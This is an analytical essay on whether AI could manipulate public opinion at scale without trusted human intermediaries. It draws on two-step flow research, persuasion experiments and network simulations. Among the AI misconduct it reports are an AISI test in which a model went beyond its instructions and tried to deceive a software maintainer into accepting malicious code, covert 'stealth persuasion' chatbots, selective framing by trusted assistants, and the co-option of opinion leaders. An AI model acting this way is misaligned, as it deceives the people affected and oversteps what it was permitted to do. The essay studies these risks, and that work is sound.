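# Does AI manipulation at scale need trusted human intermediaries?

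## The question and the two-step flow behind it

A voter can hear the argument for a universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, from a chatbot they have never used before or from an old friend over dinner. The chatbot can give figures and answer each objection as it comes. The friend probably knows fewer figures, but the voter was coming to dinner anyway, has no reason to think the friend is selling anything, and will see the friend again next week.

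According to a long line of social research, people mostly change their minds through others they trust. If that is right, anyone who wants to move a population with AI may have to go through those trusted people first. Many accounts of AI risk assume instead that a persuasive enough chatbot could move whole populations directly. This fear has some basis. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate a wider worry that a company that controls a chatbot could steer what millions of users believe.

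Persuasion here means changing what someone thinks or does through communication, whether honestly or not. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. A chatbot that openly argues for a basic income is persuading, and if it invents its figures it is also manipulating. A trusted intermediary is a person or organisation that an audience already relies on and that passes a message to them, such as a friend, a family doctor, a newspaper or a union. An opinion leader is a person whose acquaintances or followers regularly adopt their views on some subject. "At scale" means influencing enough people to change something a whole population decides or does, such as the result of an election. Scale is measured by the number of people influenced, because a machine can send a billion messages to no effect.

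### From the magic bullet to Erie County

Research on trusted people began as a study of radio and newspapers. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, a textbook history of the field by Lowery and De Fleur, describes an earlier "magic bullet" picture of propaganda, in which a message has the same direct effect on every member of the audience. It is unclear how many scholars ever held such a crude view. In the familiar story, rigorous studies disproved a naive belief in powerful media. Pooley (2006), in *Fifteen Pages that Shook the Field*, traces that story to a short passage in a book by Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld. Lazarsfeld had led many of the studies himself.

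Lazarsfeld, an Austrian-American sociologist, ran a radio research office that he took to Columbia University in 1940. He had already found that educational radio mostly missed its intended audience because its listeners were already educated. The study that made his name followed the 1940 presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie in Erie County, Ohio. In May, interviewers called at every fourth house in the county, and from those visits Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet picked about 3,000 people who matched the county's make-up. From these they drew four similar groups of 600. They interviewed one group, the main panel, seven times between May and November. They went back to each of the other groups only once, to check whether repeated questioning was changing people's answers, and found little sign that it was.

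About half of the voters had made up their minds by May, before either party had chosen its candidate. Only about 8 percent switched sides during the campaign. In its last twelve days, 54 percent heard at least one political talk on the radio and 51 percent read at least one front-page campaign story, but these were largely the same people, and the keenest followers were mostly those who had already decided. The researchers were surprised by how much people talked. When asked what political communication they had come across lately, respondents mentioned discussions with friends, relatives and acquaintances much more often than radio or print. The researchers had not planned for this, and they revised the study while it was running to collect more data on these discussions.

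Their explanation was the two-step flow, the hypothesis that media messages reach most people through opinion leaders rather than directly. In the original wording, ideas "often" pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and "from them to the less active sections of the population".

Much of this was inferred. The interviews recorded how people intended to vote, what they had read and heard, and whom they remembered talking to. They did not trace any message from a newspaper through a leader to a neighbour. The study also did not randomly assign voters to have talkative friends, so it could not separate a friend's influence from the tendency of friends to think alike already. The numbers were also less lopsided than the popular account suggests. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalls that voters who changed their minds credited other people about as often as they credited radio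 or newspapers. This measure is more relevant than how often people talked.

The two-step flow idea later reassured people about propaganda, but according to Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, it first appeared in a private 1940 report by a group that the Rockefeller Foundation had convened to plan for war propaganda. The group wanted to know how leaders could secure the public's consent. The idea then became the speculative last chapter of the Erie County book, *The People's Choice* (1944). In a 1948 paper with the sociologist Robert Merton, which Pooley summarises, Lazarsfeld allowed that media persuasion could work under one or more of three conditions: nobody is putting the opposite case, the message reinforces what the audience already thinks, or face-to-face contact backs it up. Personal contact is only one of the three, so a persuader with a monopoly of the airwaves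 might do without go-betweens.

### Decatur and the 1957 review

The follow-up study was designed to observe personal influence as it happened. Interviewers in Decatur, Illinois, questioned a sample of 800 women in June and again in August about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in *Personal Influence* in 1955. One way the team looked for opinion leaders was to ask each woman whether she knew someone who kept up with the news and whom she could trust to tell her what was really going on, which is close to asking whether she had a trusted intermediary. About half could name someone, usually a husband, a father or a male friend.

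The main analysis relied on the women's own reports of whether anyone had recently asked them for advice, and who. The researchers then looked for the people named and reached 634, of whom two-thirds confirmed the conversation, a quarter could not recall it and nearly a tenth denied that it had happened. This was a real advance on the Erie County study because it took evidence from both people in a conversation. But it confirmed only that they had talked, not that the advice had changed anything. And 693 of the 800 women qualified as opinion leaders, so the category was too broad to help a campaign choose whom to recruit.

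The comparison between personal influence and the media was also mixed. Women who had changed what they bought gave personal contacts more weight than advertisements. Personal influence was especially strong in fashion, but newspaper advertisements had a much greater effect than personal contacts on the choice of film. Opinion leadership also varied by subject, with people asking one acquaintance about clothes and another about politics.

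Katz (1957), in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, reviewed the studies to date and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". Some sixty years later, he listed corrections the idea had needed: the notion of an opinion leader was too broad, leaders and followers mostly swapped roles, two steps were probably too few, and influence tended to come from equals. He added that influential people may also lead the resistance to a change. Gitlin, in *Media Sociology*, a critique of Lazarsfeld's school, called the two-step flow probably the most influential theory in the field's dominant tradition.

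### Receiving, accepting and multiplying

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller generalized the problem in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A message changes a person's opinion only if they receive it, meaning they come across it and understand it, and then accept it as a reason for thinking something. Both steps happen within one person, whereas the two-step flow runs between people. People who follow politics receive many messages, but they know enough to notice when one clashes with their values, so they reject many of them. People who pay little attention accept more of the messages that reach them but receive few. The Erie County study had similarly found that the voters who were still open to persuasion were the ones paying little attention.

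People can receive a message without accepting it. In 1946 Lazarsfeld's office tested Mr. Biggott, a cartoon that made fun of prejudice. Many readers missed the point, and some, often those already prejudiced, reinterpreted the joke to protect their own views.

The third part of Zaller's model bears on how long an effect lasts. People answering a survey average whatever considerations come to mind, rather than looking up a stored opinion, and recent considerations come to mind most easily. A questionnaire given right after an argument therefore measures its effect when the argument is easiest to recall.

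Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply the first two conditions to AI. Most research, they point out, has asked how persuasive a chatbot is once somebody is talking to it, and has passed over the cost of getting anybody to talk. Splitting the two conditions a little further gives a simple product:

> people moved = people targeted × share reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts, **plus** whoever is moved by what those people pass on

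Reach is the share of the target population that receives the message. Effect per conversation is how far one conversation moves the average participant. As a hypothetical example of how the two multiply, suppose a campaign targets ten million voters and reaches a fifth of them, and a tenth of those have the conversation, which leaves 200,000 people. If the conversation wins over a net 10% of them, a strong result, and half of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign has moved 10,000 voters, or one in a thousand of its target. A machine twice as persuasive would move 20,000. An equally persuasive machine that got a fifth of the people it reached to talk would also move 20,000, and that improvement might be easier to achieve.

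The last term can matter too. If each of the 200,000 people repeats the argument to two friends, and it persuades a net 2% of those friends, that adds another 8,000 people before any of the effect fades.

A trusted intermediary could raise nearly every factor except the number targeted. Lowery and De Fleur give the Erie County team's reasons for thinking personal influence so effective, and these match the factors fairly closely. Opinion leaders extend reach to undecided and uninterested people whom the campaign never touches. People engage with a friend without having chosen to hear a political argument. The conversation may have a larger effect because the friend does not seem to be after anything, can adapt to objections (as a chatbot can), and rewards agreement with approval. Seeing the friend again would probably help the effect last, though neither the Erie County nor the Decatur study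 measured that. An intermediary also passes the message on by definition, but can lower a factor by garbling the message or arguing against it.

The product is rough because it treats the factors as independent when they are not. People who would choose to discuss a basic income with a chatbot differ from those who would not, and may be harder or easier to persuade. Still, the product helps define the question. AI can do without trusted people if the other factors are large enough to make up for what those people would have added.

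### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Studies report the effect per conversation in two main units. A percentage point is one person in every hundred, so support for a basic income that goes from 40 to 45 percent has risen by five percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and it lets researchers compare surveys that use different scales. If the answers follow a bell curve, an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations is enough to move someone from the middle of a hundred people, ranked from lowest answer to highest, to about 64th place.

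Velez and colleagues report two effects on opinion about a basic income in both standard deviations and percentage points. The smaller effect is 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 0.05 points on a five-point agreement scale and about 1 percentage point of support. The larger is 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponds to 0.49 points on the scale and 21 percentage points. The larger effect is about ten times the smaller in standard deviations but about twenty times in percentage points, so there is no fixed conversion between the two units. This is partly because the standard deviations come from an average of three questions, while the percentage points count only people who crossed into support on one of them, about a payment of $1,500 a month. The 1-point estimate is also imprecise, with a margin from −1.6 to 3.7.

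The two effects came from two kinds of study. In a survey experiment, researchers pay participants, randomly assign some of them to receive a message, and question them before or after. The first experiment by Chen and colleagues is typical. A chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It moved participants by 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately and 0.206 points five weeks later, so a little over half of the effect lasted. This design measures the effect of a conversation and, with a follow-up, how much of it lasts. It cannot measure reach or engagement, because the researchers pay participants to receive the message and engage with it.

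Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment, a randomised study in which people meet the message in something close to ordinary life. They built a general-purpose chatbot that argued for a view during ordinary use without disclosing that it was doing so, which they call stealth persuasion. For eight weeks it argued against the user's position on a basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. They averaged the result over everyone assigned to that chatbot, including people with whom the subject never came up, so their estimate of 0.034 already factors in how much people engaged with the subject. The 0.36 comes from a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey at the end of the same study.

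Neither design matches ordinary life exactly. Velez and colleagues paid the people in their field experiment to have at least ten conversations a week, which is more engagement than a company could count on. Survey experiments can also understate a chatbot's influence, because they usually test one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. People may have some trust in a chatbot they use every day, and it can return to the subject the next week.

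## Four views of how AI could reach a mass audience

Research on trusted people can be read as good news about AI, because it seems to limit what a persuasive machine could do to public opinion. Writers who find it reassuring usually give only part of the reasoning. The full argument has five steps:

1. To manipulate a population, someone has to get many people to hear a message and believe it.
2. People accept contested claims mainly from sources they trust.
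3. Only humans and their institutions hold that trust.
4. So AI can manipulate a population only through trusted humans.
5. So persuasive AI poses a limited danger.

The word "contested" matters in step 2 because people can believe a stranger who says a shop closes at six without trusting that stranger. Step 4 follows from the first three steps, except for a small gap left by the word "mainly". Step 5 follows from step 4 only with the further premise that trusted people will refuse to carry the message, notice that someone is using them, or cost too much to recruit.

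Necessity is the view that all five steps hold. Bypass is the view that AI can persuade people without a human intermediary. It rejects step 2, at least for conversation, where a good enough argument may persuade people without trust. Co-option is the view that AI, or whoever uses it, will work through trusted people by paying, deceiving, persuading or imitating them. It accepts step 4 but rejects step 5. Replacement is the view that AI can itself become the trusted intermediary, so it rejects step 3. Several writers hold more than one of these views.

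### Why people are hard to persuade

The fullest case that trusted human intermediaries are necessary comes from Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist who studies how people evaluate what others tell them. He argues that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average, because listeners who mostly lost out would evolve to stop listening. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another, and they usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Humans depend on other people's information for almost everything, and Mercier argues that they can do so because they check it. He calls the mental habits they use to check it "open vigilance".

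The most basic way people evaluate a claim is to compare it with what they already believe. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in the garden will doubt it because it clashes with what they know. People can still accept such a claim if the speaker gives a good argument or if they trust the speaker, as most people would trust a friend who knows computers on which one to buy. Trust depends on whether the speaker knows the truth and whether they have any reason to hide it. A sensible person would not trust even a brother who tells them to fold in a poker game. Mercier's *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) concludes that these mechanisms make people largely immune to mass persuasion.

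A passenger who sees an advertisement on the subway, for example, cannot judge how much the advertiser knows and suspects a motive, and the poster has no room for a real argument. Without trust or a real argument, people respond according to whether the message fits what they already think. Wearing people down does not help either. In the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them read Mao for hours, but won almost no real converts.

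In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host Rob Wiblin asked Mercier whether AI might change this by flooding the internet with articles, writing better than any human advocate, tailoring arguments to each reader, or producing so much junk that people give up on finding the truth. Mercier replied to most of these that attention is scarce. There is already far more to read on any subject than anyone will read, and he thinks that friends, colleagues and large news organisations largely decide what people see. An opinion article costs a few thousand dollars to commission, and getting it read costs much more. If an AI wrote a more persuasive book than any human could, he said, "five people" would read it, and they would probably already have strong views.

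Mercier expects people to deal with the junk by relying on whoever vouches for a story and has a reputation to lose if it turns out false. He also thinks tailored arguments are unlikely to spread, because people follow the news partly to talk about it. An argument that appeals to only one person gives that person nothing worth repeating, so the two-step flow stops with the first listener.

In Mercier's account, intermediaries both influence what people hear and vouch for it. He cautions that he knows much more about misinformation than about language models.

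Two more recent writers focus on the problem of getting heard. Both accept that chatbots persuade people in experiments, which was much less clear in 2024. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects these bottlenecks to restrain good uses as well as bad ones such as manipulation, so a chatbot that could talk smokers into quitting would struggle to get them to listen.

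Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI systems that beat expert persuaders in studies. If those systems worked as well outside the studies, he argues, the results should be visible. He finds little sign of them in the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, in foreign influence operations or in fake accounts on social media. He thinks this is because the studies make persuasion easy. Participants have signed up to pay attention, probably do not hold their beliefs very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trusted source by default, whereas a political canvasser first has to get people to listen.

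This is a fair test of advertisements and bot accounts but a weaker test of conversation, because much of what Tadepalli examined was not conversation, and because an effect too small to stand out in national results could still decide a close race. He also sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, where getting people's attention would be much less of a problem.

The attention argument also supports only part of the case that trusted intermediaries are necessary. If AI cannot make people listen, the danger is smaller (step 5), but this does not show that only trusted people can make them listen. Paid campaigns and entertaining videos can get attention without anyone's trust.

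A 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, comes closer to the two-step flow. *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits* criticises the habit of scoring propaganda by how many listeners each message wins or loses. According to the post, propaganda aims to create "human conduits", people who take in a message and repeat it to friends in private conversation. Even a radio broadcast becomes personal this way, because each carrier adapts it to the friend they are talking to. The friend also believes it more readily than they would believe a poster, which obviously comes from a stranger with money and a purpose. The post suggests that this is why propaganda posters went out of fashion while radio and television, which were less blatant, survived. It also suggests that authoritarian elites value censorship because it stops these chains of conversation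 before they start.

The post offers reasoning but almost no data. One of its assumptions, that people write much cleverer and more charming posts than language models do, is also out of date. The part about trust has held up better, because a machine that can write a better post than someone's cousin still lacks the cousin's standing in the family.

### Persuading people directly

Some of the best-known people in the AI industry expect AI to bypass trusted human intermediaries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

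Mercier's own theory allows for this, because a good argument can overcome people's vigilance even if they don't trust its source. His favourite example is from mathematics. Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert had spent years looking for simple logical foundations for the whole subject when Kurt Gödel proved that there could be none. In Mercier's telling, they gave up as soon as they read the proof. They didn't need to trust Gödel, because they could check his reasoning.

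Mercier thinks mass persuasion cannot work this way because advertisements and broadcasts have no time for argument. He says a long talk with someone the listener has no reason to distrust can change minds, but it is hard to see how to scale that up. A chatbot seems able to do so, since it can hold a million such talks at once and answer each person's objections as they come. In the same interview, Mercier agreed that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could talk to each of them personally. His remaining objection was that people do not have the time. His disagreement with the bypass view is therefore narrower than it first appears, because both sides think argument works and differ only on whether enough people will sit through a long talk with a machine.

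Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that arguments from a machine can persuade people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, they compared AI systems with professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn a cash bonus. Its advantage seems to have come from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a persuader may not need to be known or liked. The researchers conclude, in a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), that the open question is "how, where, and on whose behalf" people will use this ability.

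However, a fact persuades only someone who believes it, and people rarely check a chatbot's figures in the middle of a conversation. Tadepalli's point about default trust applies here. The experiments may show that argument can replace trust, or only that people extend a little trust to any source they have no reason to suspect. Step 2 could mean that people need a positive reason to trust a source, such as years of friendship, or only that they must not distrust it. The success of an unfamiliar chatbot counts heavily against the first reading but is expected under the second.

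AI may even be more persuasive when people know it is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and ended up more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having either no real opinions or fixed ones, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. The Erie County researchers thought friends were influential partly because they reward agreement, but in Tomaino's studies the lack of any such relationship seems to have made people less resistant. Exercise timing is an easier subject than abortion or immigration, though, because fewer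 people have a stake in it and changing their minds is unlikely to upset their friends.

An older argument for going directly to individuals concerns political campaigns rather than chatbots. In *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, Bennett and Manheim (2006) proposed that American campaigns were moving from a two-step flow through opinion leaders to a one-step flow, in which campaigns use data to aim messages at individuals. They attributed the shift to new communication technology and a change in how individuals relate to society. Opinion leaders had mattered because they could reframe an issue for their followers, but Bennett and Manheim thought that leaders were now more likely to reinforce opinions their followers already leaned towards, and so less likely to lead.

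Bennett and Iyengar (2008) point out that at the time of the two-step flow studies, many Americans belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations, and that such groups filtered what people took from the media. The Erie County findings may therefore describe that society better than people in general. Mercier would presumably answer that people were judging whom to trust long before these organisations existed. Both could be right if people are always careful about whom they trust, but the people they trust change over time.

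The one-step flow also explains how a message reaches people better than how it changes their minds. Targeting mostly selects people who already lean toward the message, and they need neither trust nor argument to accept it. That helps get supporters to vote, but persuading people of something they were not inclined to believe takes trust or argument, which conversational AI might supply. The theory was also awkwardly timed, appearing in 2006, the year Facebook opened to the general public and gave friends a new way to pass messages on.

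### Working through trusted people

Someone who takes the co-option view can agree with nearly everything Mercier says about trust but draw a different conclusion. If people believe their doctor, their pastor or a favourite podcaster, a manipulator knows to approach those trusted figures.

The "human conduits" post suggests that AI-run accounts might search social networks for the people who are best at giving a message a human touch, and then concentrate on them. This would be efficient if a few people carry messages much further than everyone else, which the post assumes without measuring it. One commenter added that the people who run local churches and community groups are probably already used to outreach. The post also repeats a *New York Times* claim that Russian intelligence agencies send agents to the West to recruit talented young people and start grassroots movements. If that is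 true, co-option is an old method that would take fewer resources with AI.

In the interview with Mercier, Wiblin similarly remarked that a Harvard academic who says something false about their own subject on public television does far more damage than a Russian botnet, and Mercier agreed. They concluded that institutions must stay honest to deserve their audiences, but a manipulator could conclude that one credible academic is more useful than a great many fake accounts.

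AI has already helped people gain trust under false pretences. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, lists several cases. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as computer staff at Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to recruit more people. The most suggestive case comes from AISI's own testing in the summer of 2026. While trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, a model went beyond its instructions and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source software project into accepting malicious code. Everyone who installs such software relies on the maintainer's judgement, so deceiving one person could affect all of them. AISI notes that these examples don't show how effective this kind of influence is.

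Co-option looks more natural when persuasion is defined broadly. Most experiments measure whether one conversation shifts one opinion. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch also counts building relationships, directing people's attention and changing what people take to be common knowledge. Linch's *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) describes a superhuman persuader as something better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, which need not resemble a hypnosis machine. Clinton and Zhou did much of their work through allies, aides and officials, who brought the support of their own followers. Linch thinks current AI is already very good in short test conversations but puts its real-world ability somewhere between an ordinary person's and a professional's, so the worry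 is mainly about future systems.

Another difficulty with co-option, which its supporters tend to overlook, is that an honest argument may work less well on opinion leaders than on their followers. Opinion leaders usually follow their subject closely, and in Zaller's model well-informed people reject many of the messages they receive. Paying, deceiving or imitating opinion leaders avoids this problem but creates others. A podcaster found to have taken a government's money may lose the audience that made them worth paying, and a swarm of AI-run accounts posing as a community has to stay convincing to people who know the real one.

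### Becoming the trusted source

*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from 2021, makes the most detailed case that AI could replace trusted human intermediaries, though it first concedes a lot to sceptics. It gives an evolutionary argument, much like Mercier's, that people should be hard to manipulate in short interactions with someone they have no reason to trust. It finds no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people, and guesses that friends and partners affect people's views much more than campaigns do. But it attributes that influence largely to time. A spouse has thousands of hours to change someone's mind. A campaign can't give every voter that much individual attention, but an AI could come close.

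The essay describes two ways this could happen. An AI companion might form an emotional bond with its user over several months, then affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, except that somebody else could choose the opinions. An AI assistant would earn trust by giving good answers to everyday questions whose answers the user can check. The user then starts to expect it to be more reliable than their friends on questions they cannot check. Eventually they let it summarise the news for them, and it controls much of what they hear.

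This is close to how Mercier describes people learning whom to trust. If a friend fixes someone's computer, that person concludes that the friend is good with computers and asks again next time. A chatbot that fixes the computer earns the same confidence in its competence. But Mercier's account also requires that the source have no reason to mislead. A hundred good recipes are evidence that an assistant is competent at cooking advice, but not of what its owner would like people to think about taxes. Careful users would judge competence and motive separately, but it is unclear how many do.

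The essay also suggests that an AI could get around the fading of persuasive effects without permanently changing anyone's mind about anything. It would need to convince people that it gives better advice than the alternatives, and have them come back before that impression wears off.

The author guessed that the persuasive companion had a 30 percent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans, and gave the assistant the same odds, but called these numbers "very made-up". Five years later, some of what the essay describes is ordinary. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the midterm elections that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. However,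 people can use a source without trusting it.

A trusted assistant could mislead people without lying. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that such systems would influence both how people think and what information they see, and could mislead them by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. The post offers this as a hunch, but it identifies a real gap in Mercier's defences, because checking each statement against what one knows will not reveal that a set of true statements leaves out the important ones. This could also happen without anyone planning it. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, companies that train AI on customers' reactions will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. That would reinforce users' existing beliefs more than it would change them, though it could also make users fonder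 of the source.

AI faces two obstacles to replacing trusted human intermediaries. First, users usually choose the subject, and chatbots cannot force them into overt persuasion, as *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* points out. An assistant that keeps bringing up politics unprompted starts to look manipulative. Second, concern for its reputation could restrain a company, as it does a newspaper, but only if people notice the slant. People noticed Grok's because it raised South Africa in conversations about baseball. A mild slant in millions of private conversations would be much harder to spot, because users rarely compare the answers they get.

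### What each view predicts

The four views lead to different expectations about things that researchers can observe.

| | Necessity | Bypass | Co-option | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audience AI gets on its own** | Small, and mostly people who already agree | Large, once talking to AI is common | Small, but its recruits bring their own audiences | Large, because people come to it for other reasons |
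| **Role of source trust** | Decisive, and AI lacks it | Minor if the argument is good | Decisive, so AI borrows it from people | Decisive, and AI earns it through use |
| **Onward sharing** | Rare, unless a trusted person takes up the message | Unnecessary | Does most of the work | Unnecessary, since friends ask the chatbot themselves |
| **Covert campaigns** | Fake accounts fail | Unknown accounts succeed if people will talk to them | They succeed behind real or well-imitated trusted people | They succeed by slanting a chatbot people already use |
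| **Chatbot use** | Handy for tasks, with little effect on contested opinions | A first conversation can change a mind | Matters most among opinion leaders | Influence grows with months of use |

Bypass and replacement are easy to confuse because on both views AI persuades people with no human in between. They differ most over a first conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. If argument is enough, as the bypass view holds, that conversation should be about as persuasive as one with a chatbot the person has used for a year. The familiar chatbot should have a clear advantage, at least on contested subjects, if persuasion depends on trust, as the replacement view holds.

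Failed bot campaigns are weaker evidence for necessity than they might seem, because all four views are compatible with the failure of fake accounts that nobody follows or talks to. A campaign would favour necessity over co-option only if it failed even though real, respected people spread its message.

### Where the views part

Much depends on how much trust people need before a source can influence them. If they only need to have no reason for suspicion, an unfamiliar chatbot can influence them until someone gives them a reason, for instance by revealing who paid for it. Bypassing human intermediaries would then work best in secret, and a rule requiring persuaders to identify themselves would be a serious obstacle. If people need a history with the source, secrecy helps much less, and an AI must either build that history or work through someone who already has it.

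Another disagreement is about who starts the conversation. The bottleneck that Simon and Tadepalli describe most affects campaigns that message strangers. It affects a company less if people already open its chatbot every morning. That company has its users' attention but does not control what they want to talk about, so it is unclear how often ordinary use brings up a topic worth manipulating them about.

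The views also diverge on whether people repeat what a chatbot tells them. Mercier expects a tailored argument to go no further than the person it was made for. If so, AI has to persuade people one at a time. But a chatbot that persuades by supplying facts may give its users something to pass on. If they do, AI could persuade opinion leaders who then persuade others, as in the two-step flow, and the average effect per conversation would understate its influence.

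The disagreement about co-option is over how trusted people behave. The reassuring conclusion in step 5 holds only if most of them turn down a bad message or see through it, even when an AI can correspond patiently with thousands of them at once and needs only some to agree. Replacement depends on whether users who trust a chatbot about tax forms and rashes will also trust it about political candidates.

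All four views assume, as in step 1, that manipulation matters only when it reaches many people. Linch gives a reason to doubt this, which is that a persuader can sometimes succeed by changing what people expect of one another, without changing what any of them privately wants. In Linch's example, each general in a group comes to believe that all the others support a coup. That belief can make the coup happen, and the persuader needs to reach only the generals.

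## How much influence travels through opinion leaders and friends

The second step of the necessity argument is that people accept contested claims mainly from sources they trust. This is a claim about people, so researchers could test it long before anyone could argue with a chatbot. The ideal experiment would send the same message to two similar groups, through a friend in one and a stranger in the other. Few studies come close to this. Most measure only one kind of messenger, and the outcomes they study vary widely, from hearing a piece of news to changing a vote or joining a massacre.

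### Hearing the news and believing it

Early critics of the two-step flow pointed out that people rarely need a friend to tell them the news. In *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (1960), Deutschmann and Danielson asked people how they had first heard about events such as President Eisenhower's stroke, and found that most had heard from radio, television or a newspaper. They urged colleagues to apply the two-step hypothesis "with caution" when describing how people first get information.

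This weakens the idea less than it might seem to, because a voter can learn from television that a candidate has proposed a basic income and still wait to hear what their friends think of it. In Zaller's terms, people can receive a message from the media while their friends influence whether they accept it. Both routes also appear online. Hilbert and colleagues (2017), in *One Step, Two Step, Network Step?*, studied Twitter during citizen protests in Chile and found that ordinary users mostly mentioned intermediaries, but also accounted directly for 80 to 90 percent of the mentions that traditional news outlets received.

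Gitlin disputed the inference Katz and Lazarsfeld drew from their Decatur interviews. By their own count, 58 percent of the changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the woman interviewed could remember. Gitlin also objected that the study defined influence too narrowly, as a change of mind that an interviewer could detect between June and August. On that definition, a newspaper has no influence when it reinforces what its readers already believe or determines which subjects they think about.

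Katz defended the tradition in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*. He noted that both Marxists and traditionalists took comfort in the idea that the media cannot easily make classes and cultures think the same, and he complained that critics wanted to shelve the research instead of building on it. The 58 percent figure cannot settle the argument, because people forget conversations and may not notice how a newspaper has changed their views. But it shows that the study most often cited as evidence for personal influence found many changes of opinion with no visible go-between.

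### Whether a few influential people matter

If a minority of opinion leaders shapes what everyone else thinks, as the two-step flow holds, it also seems that persuaders need to win over only that minority. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) used computer simulations to test whether this follows.

The simulated population has 10,000 people, each choosing between two options, such as opposing or supporting a basic income. Everyone starts out opposed. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the people they listen to who must switch before they do. In the main simulations, the average threshold is 18 percent. At that threshold, someone who listens to five people will switch as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent, but someone who listens to six will wait for a second, because one in six is only about 17 percent.

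The simulation converts one person at random. Usually a few contacts switch and the change dies out within a step or two, but sometimes it becomes a large cascade, which Watts and Dodds define as one that reaches more than 1,000 people. A large cascade requires a critical mass of people who will switch after a single contact does, with enough of them connected to one another to form a chain through the whole network. Once they have switched, more resistant people switch too because several of their contacts have.

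Whether a critical mass exists depends mainly on the network. A change cannot travel far if people have too few connections, and if they have too many, a single convert is too small a share of anyone's contacts to matter. Large cascades are possible only between these extremes, where almost anyone can start one. Watts and Dodds compare this to a forest fire, whose size depends on the wind and the dryness of the wood and hardly at all on the spark.

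In the simulations, "influentials" are the best-connected tenth of the population. When the average person influences three others, an influential influences about six, but the cascades they start are barely larger than average. One reason is that people with many contacts also listen to many people, so they are harder to convert. Early adopters tend to be easy to influence and are rarely influentials.

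Watts and Dodds then changed their assumptions to give influentials a better chance. In one version, the best-connected person influenced 119 others, about forty times the average. Influentials could then start cascades more than ten times as large as other people could, but only where conditions barely allowed cascades. Cascades were also less successful overall, because the people needed to pass the change along had fewer connections. In another version, where people belonged to groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than ordinary people did. In a third, opinions spread like a disease, so well-connected people were easier to convert instead of harder. Even there, the advantage of starting with an influential was smaller than the difference in number of contacts between influentials and ordinary people.

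These results come from a model, and Watts and Dodds say that little is known about the structure of real influence networks. A different model, in *Social Structure and Opinion Formation*, predicts that a small number of people with many social connections can have a larger effect on opinion than people with few. Watts and Dodds also leave newspaper columnists, television hosts and popular bloggers out of their simulations because they count their influence as media influence, so the results don't measure the influence of a podcaster with a million listeners.

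The simulations weaken the case for special leaders, but not for personal influence among acquaintances, since every change in them still passes from one person to another. They also cast doubt on the suggestion in the "human conduits" post that a manipulator should look for the few people best able to spread a message. Finding many easily persuaded people who know one another could work better.

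### When one contact is not enough

The threshold model implies that a single contact, however persuasive, will never be enough to change some people's behaviour. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019), which reviews this family of models, describes such people as "stable" and in need of strong social influence before they follow their acquaintances. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy call something a complex contagion if it spreads to a person only after several of their contacts have adopted it. A rumour is a simple contagion, because people can repeat it after hearing it once. Joining an illegal demonstration is more likely to be a complex one. Someone with only one friend going may worry about being arrested in a tiny crowd, and will feel safer if five friends are going.

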